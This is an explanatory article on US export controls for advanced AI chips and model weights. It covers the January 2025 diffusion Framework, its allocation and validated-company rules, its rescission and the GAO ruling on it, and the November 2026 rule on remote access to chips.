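In October 2024 BIS had begun letting data centre operators apply for advance approval, called "validated end user" status, to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. The Framework split this status into a national version and a universal one. Chips bought under either did not count against the host country's allocation.

National status was open to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A company needed a separate authorisation, with its own limit, for each country where it wanted to operate. The limit was to start at 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2025, rise by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that, and reach 320,000 in 2027. BIS said these limits would keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most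 advanced models to need.

A country could have several nationally validated companies. Three of them could together have installed 960,000 H100-equivalents in Saudi Arabia by 2027. The limit of 50,000 chips per country was thus in effect a limit on companies without validated status, and BIS intended it partly as an incentive to apply. The regulation is inconsistent about whether national status required an agreement between the two governments. One part makes an agreement a condition, and another states only that officials may seek one.

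Companies from the United States and the listed partners could apply for Universal status. One authorisation let a company build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS was to decide on complete applications within 30 days. An authorised company had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre, and 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries.

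BIS set limits for universally validated companies as shares of their total AI computing power instead of fixed quantities. A company could place no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and the listed partners, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS counted computing power owned by a company's parents and subsidiaries toward its total.

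Suppose an American cloud company owns one million H100-equivalents:

- It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
- It can place up to 250,000 outside the United States and the listed partners.
- It can place up to 70,000 of those in any one country, so it needs at least four countries to use the full 250,000.
- If it does use the full 250,000, it can put at most another 250,000 in the listed partners, since the two together make up the half it can keep abroad.

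If this company already had 70,000 in India and wanted 80,000, it would first have to increase its total to about 1.14 million. Much of that increase would have to be in the United States, which is what BIS wanted.

The percentage limits suited very large companies. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have placed only 7,000 in India under universal status, but 40,000 from the start under national status. Even a company with a million, which could have placed 70,000 in a single country under universal status, would have been allowed more under national status from the third quarter of 2025, when that limit reached 80,000. Universal status would still have been faster and simpler, because the company would not have needed a new approval for each country.

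### Conditions for validated companies

Both kinds of validated company had to accept many conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws, lists them in full.

The basic security standard was FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies also had to protect the chips from tampering and plan for attempts to seize them. They had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

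The ownership conditions were mainly about China. A validated company and its affiliates could not have ties, including joint research, to the military or intelligence organisations that US export rules restrict. The company had to report Chinese shareholders and lenders, except for very small investments in companies listed on a partner country's stock exchange. It also had to show that it did not depend on Chinese companies for advanced AI chips or networking equipment. A data centre operator in the Gulf would therefore have had to choose between Huawei's best processors and large supplies of Nvidia's.

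Twice a year, each company had to report how many controlled chips it had, of what type and where. Nationally validated companies also had to list their customers, and BIS could inspect records and sites. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would show that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to a signal from a secure server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status and its access to chips.

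### The control on model weights

The Framework was also the first US rule to control the weights of general AI models. BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published them. It chose training computation because it thought this was a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

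For a simple neural network, BIS gave this method of counting:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training requires per parameter for each example. The model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce an output, then about four more operations to correct its weights. For a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

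BIS anticipated that developers might get around the threshold by training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. If such output made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, and the larger model was unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the larger model and to generate the data. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would count as more than 1.1 × 10²⁶ if it was trained on enough data from an unpublished model that had itself used 8 × 10²⁵.

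No model that existed in January 2025 met the threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). BIS chose that threshold partly for that reason. Companies had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models, so BIS thought a lower one would be ineffective.

Under the chip limits, a country could still have trained a model above the weight threshold by putting its whole allocation into one data centre. If H100s run at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 50,000 of them would need about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 1,700 would need nearly five years, which is too slow to be useful. BIS presumably expected the most advanced models to have moved well beyond 10²⁶ operations by the time any country did this.

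### Published models and the rising floor

BIS exempted published weights because small companies and independent safety researchers rely on them, and because it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Developers could also build on a published model without being subject to the control, up to a limit. ECCN 4E091 sets that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ further operations or 25 per cent of the training total, whichever is higher, although the preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

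The threshold was also meant to rise as open models improved. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. Later improvements in efficiency could not lower the threshold.

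This works less well if open models become capable without using much computation. An open model that matched the best closed ones but took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would not raise the threshold. Closed models above 10²⁶ would still be subject to export controls even if they were no better than the open one, contrary to the reasoning in the preamble.

### Foreign models and foreign customers

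Companies based in the United States and the listed partner countries could keep controlled weights in any country outside Macau and the arms-embargoed group, if the site met the main security standards and no other organisation used the machines holding the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had reviewed. For a two-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than about 130 kilobytes per second. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence to receive controlled weights, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.

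A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, which in practice meant nearly any model trained on Nvidia's best chips. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in São Paulo would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Argentina, and would probably not have got one. It could have published the weights openly without a licence.

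BIS also restricted training as a service, since a customer who rents chips can take the finished weights home. Validated companies needed permission to train a controlled model outside the United States and the listed partners, or to rent chips to a company based elsewhere for such training. They could still rent chips to such customers for running models, and could adapt a controlled model using up to 25 per cent as many operations as its original training. BIS warned cloud companies in the United States about American subsidiaries of foreign firms. If such a customer wanted to train a controlled model, the cloud company had to ask whether it planned to export the weights, and risked helping the customer break the law if it ignored the danger of export.

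Enforcement would have depended heavily on developers' honesty. An official could work out from a file of weights how many parameters a model had but not how much data it was trained on, and so could not tell from the file alone whether the model was above the threshold. BIS let developers classify their own models using official guidance. For a model trained abroad, BIS would have had to learn how the developer trained it, on which chips, and where the weights went afterwards. BIS acknowledged that anyone with basic equipment can copy and send weights, and that it would be difficult to stop them from spreading after a single leak. Its best way to put pressure on foreign developers was probably through the supply of chips, which they would need for their next model.

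## The dispute over the Framework and its rescission, 2025 to 2026

Supporters and critics of the Framework disagreed most about how long other countries would keep needing American chips. Gina Raimondo told reporters that the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while letting partner countries share its benefits. Jake Sullivan wanted the most advanced AI work to stay in the United States and with its closest allies rather than move abroad as battery and renewable energy manufacturing had. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that leading in AI was fundamental to national security because of the military, intelligence and economic capabilities it would bring.

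Officials also saw the chips as leverage. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. The Framework would have made such bargains routine. Governments that accepted American security terms could earn larger allocations, and companies that did so could earn validated status.

### The objections and the replies

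Companies objected mainly that buyers would turn to China. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, predicted that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and hand it to Chinese ones. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it a gift to China's AI sector. He accepted the security conditions but wanted the quantity limits removed, because customers in countries such as Switzerland or India could not base their plans on a supplier whose government might cut them off.

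Glueck's figure is hard to believe, since sales to the listed partners were almost unrestricted and the Framework allowed large sales elsewhere. China also had few chips to offer. Kessler of BIS put Huawei's 2025 output at no more than 200,000 AI chips. Even if Huawei had exported all of them and each had matched an H100, they would have equalled the basic three-year allocations of only four countries. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the policy at the White House, argued at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that Huawei was falling further behind. He projected that its total output of AI computing power would drop from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

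Smith's version of the objection is stronger because it concerns the long run. A government choosing a supplier for the next decade considers more than which chips are available this year, and steady foreign demand would help Huawei grow. Lennart Heim, then at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, thought American leverage was real but would weaken as alternatives appeared. On that view, the Framework could give the United States more time, but only if BIS had the staff to run it.

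European critics objected that the Framework treated EU members differently. It listed ten of the 27 as partners and excluded the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS had some reason to treat member states differently, because it had chosen partners partly for their measures against diversion and EU governments issue export licences separately. But goods move between member states without customs checks, so a chip sold to a German company could be driven into Poland, and BIS would have relied on the buyer's certificate to prevent this.

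Poland, a NATO ally, publicly objected to being placed in a lower tier, as did Switzerland. The White House could answer that most orders were small enough to need no licence. That addressed the supply of chips but not the insult of a lower tier, and BIS had not yet signed an agreement with any government to raise its country's chip allocation.

The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had written a "novel, complex, and economically significant" system without formally consulting companies. It also disputed the preamble's claim that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. The complaint about complexity is fair, because the regulation was inconsistent on points as basic as whether national validated status required an agreement between governments.

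Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, also attacked the timing, calling the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret in the Biden administration's last days. Raimondo replied that companies had 120 days to comment and that she expected the next administration might make changes. The long delay before compliance gave Trump's officials a real choice about the rule and let them drop it before any company had built a business around it.

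Anthropic was the Framework's most prominent supporter among AI developers. In April 2025 it urged the government to keep the Framework, lower the number of chips a buyer could get without a licence, and spend more on enforcement. It also wanted to make it easier for countries with secure data centres to obtain larger quantities. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in a false pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Anthropic competes with the developers that foreign buyers might supply.

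### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce had already called the Framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler rule", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce it. According to the press release, the Framework would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that the decision gave America "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to lead the next industrial revolution".

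BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes:

- A policy statement warned that existing rules could require a licence to supply chips to anyone training AI models for companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. The supplier had to know that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.
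- Guidance for industry listed warning signs of diversion and checks to make on new customers, especially cloud companies.
- A notice about Chinese AI chips named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumed that Huawei had obtained them in breach of US rules, so a company that used them might break a separate ban on dealing in illegally exported goods.

These documents were much narrower than the Framework. The policy statement did not restrict most commercial training for Chinese customers, because a cloud company would rarely know that a model was meant for weapons or spying. The industry guidance suggested extra checks for companies but required none.

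Trump was in the Gulf that week, and his administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the Framework, the UAE's basic allocation would have been 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, although validated companies could have added far more.

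### A rule in force but not enforced

The Framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because BIS could remove it only by issuing another rule, not by press release. One version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while another said it had "initiated" one. BIS can change export rules without taking comments first, as it did when it issued the Framework, so procedure does not explain the long wait that followed.

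In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has a limited time to strike the rule down by a simplified procedure.

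GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, found that the rescission planned in the announcement was not yet a final action, since Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. It found that the order not to enforce the Framework was final, and that it was a rule because it applied to every company, had future effect and changed policy.

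Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO has accepted that argument when people's underlying duties stay the same. In 2024, for example, it found that the Education Department had not made a rule when it postponed penalties for missed student loan payments, because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. Here the GAO found that Commerce had suspended the duties themselves. It pointed to Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal matter.

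The decision had little practical force, and BIS kept to its policy. The GAO could not make Commerce submit the announcement, and any resolution against it would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. On 18 May, Warren had the decision printed in the Senate's record, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces.

Exporters still faced a legal risk, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained to its clients. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that sold 5,000 H100s to an Indian buyer in late 2025 without a licence, for example, would have broken a rule that was still in force, with a press release as its main protection. A later administration could in principle have brought a case, although the company would have had a good argument that it had relied on the government's statement.

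On 26 February 2026, a draft of the promised replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without a formal announcement and named no substitute, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026).

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries abroad

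On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that the administration had in effect stopped requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported.

The allegation rested on how BIS had drafted the Framework. BIS had introduced that licence requirement in 2023, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025 it moved the part covering top-grade chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Framework. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia then ordered Nvidia's best chips, section 744.23 would no longer cover them, and section 742.6 would cover them only through a requirement that BIS had apparently suspended.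 The doubt arose only for the most powerful chips, because the weaker 3A090.b chips had stayed in section 744.23.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded on Sunday 31 May with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that sellers still needed the licence. It explained that the requirement predated the Framework and so had never been affected by the decision not to enforce the Framework. A spokesperson also said the requirement remained in effect. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials nevertheless spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had left a loophole.

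The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the better legal argument. If the Framework was in force, section 742.6 required a licence. If companies were to act as though BIS had never issued it, the old section 744.23 required one. There is a gap only if a seller accepts the Framework's deletion from section 744.23 and ignores its addition to section 742.6. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, also set out a policy of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad, which would have made no sense if sales to them needed no licence.

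Still, a seller could make that mistake in good faith. The May 2025 press release made no exception for older duties that BIS had moved into the Framework, and BIS took a year to clarify the matter. The GAO, too, had just described the announcement as suspending the Framework's licence requirements in general.

Nobody has published a count of any chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought this way. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, treats the guidance as an admission of failure. Its main evidence is that orders from Southeast Asia had surged and that BIS let data centre operators keep using chips they already had. Both facts are consistent with large unlicensed sales, but the region was also building data centres for many other customers, and BIS may have wanted to avoid shutting down operators who had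 acted in good faith. FDD's call for a congressional inquiry is easier to support than its conclusion, because sellers' records could show how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and kept

Chinese companies could rent chips as well as buy them, and by November 2026 attention had turned to Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. The company had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

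BIS released an interim final rule in the middle of that month, which took effect on 19 November. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim their own regulations in this way, and BIS did not explain why it did.

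The rule finally removed most of the Framework, including the worldwide licence requirement and the country allocations. It also abolished the control on model weights and the accompanying foreign direct product rule, so closed model weights are outside any specific US export control, as they were before January 2025. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, adds that BIS deleted the limits on validated data centre companies.

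*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Framework "has never been enforced". This seems to conflict with the guidance of 31 May, in which BIS said it was still applying a licence requirement in a paragraph the Framework had rewritten. BIS could argue that it was enforcing only the requirement that existed before the Framework.

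Morrison Foerster points to two parts of the Framework that survived: the licence exception that lets manufacturers move chips through their supply chains, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS needs that reach to apply the new controls to foreign-made chips.

### The new controls on countries and data centres

BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for the groups of countries it treats with caution. It then extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these five countries without a licence if the seller reports the transactions. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

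The larger change concerns rented computing power. BIS advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule works around those opinions by controlling the chips rather than the service. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs the licence. Officials judge applications case by case.

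Running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Framework's threshold for controlling model weights. The limit is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site without a licence, but it allows considerable use of existing models. BIS adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, but a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be more useful for running models than for training a large one.

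BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its customers are running.

The two regimes differ most in their treatment of countries outside the China question:

| | Framework, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
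|---|---|---|
| Licence for top-grade chips | Every country, with exceptions | Countries already treated with caution, plus five |
| Limits on quantity bought | By buyer, country and validated company | None |
| American companies' data centres abroad | Shares of total computing power, under universal status | No licence in the five added countries, with reporting |
| Renting to Chinese-headquartered companies | Restrictions on training the largest models | Licence above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
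| Closed model weights | Licence from 10²⁶ operations | No specific control |

Swiss and Polish buyers gained most from the change, because they no longer need a licence or a share of a national allocation. A Singaporean cloud company, by contrast, needs a licence, while its American competitors in Singapore are exempt. It also can no longer use the Framework's allowance of 1,700 H100-equivalents a year.

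The rule could appeal to supporters of both looser and tighter controls. Gayed called it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar praised it as an important step in keeping chips from China.

The first monthly reporting cycle for sales to American companies in the five countries began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies have until 17 February to obtain a licence, or BIS may restrict their future chip supplies.
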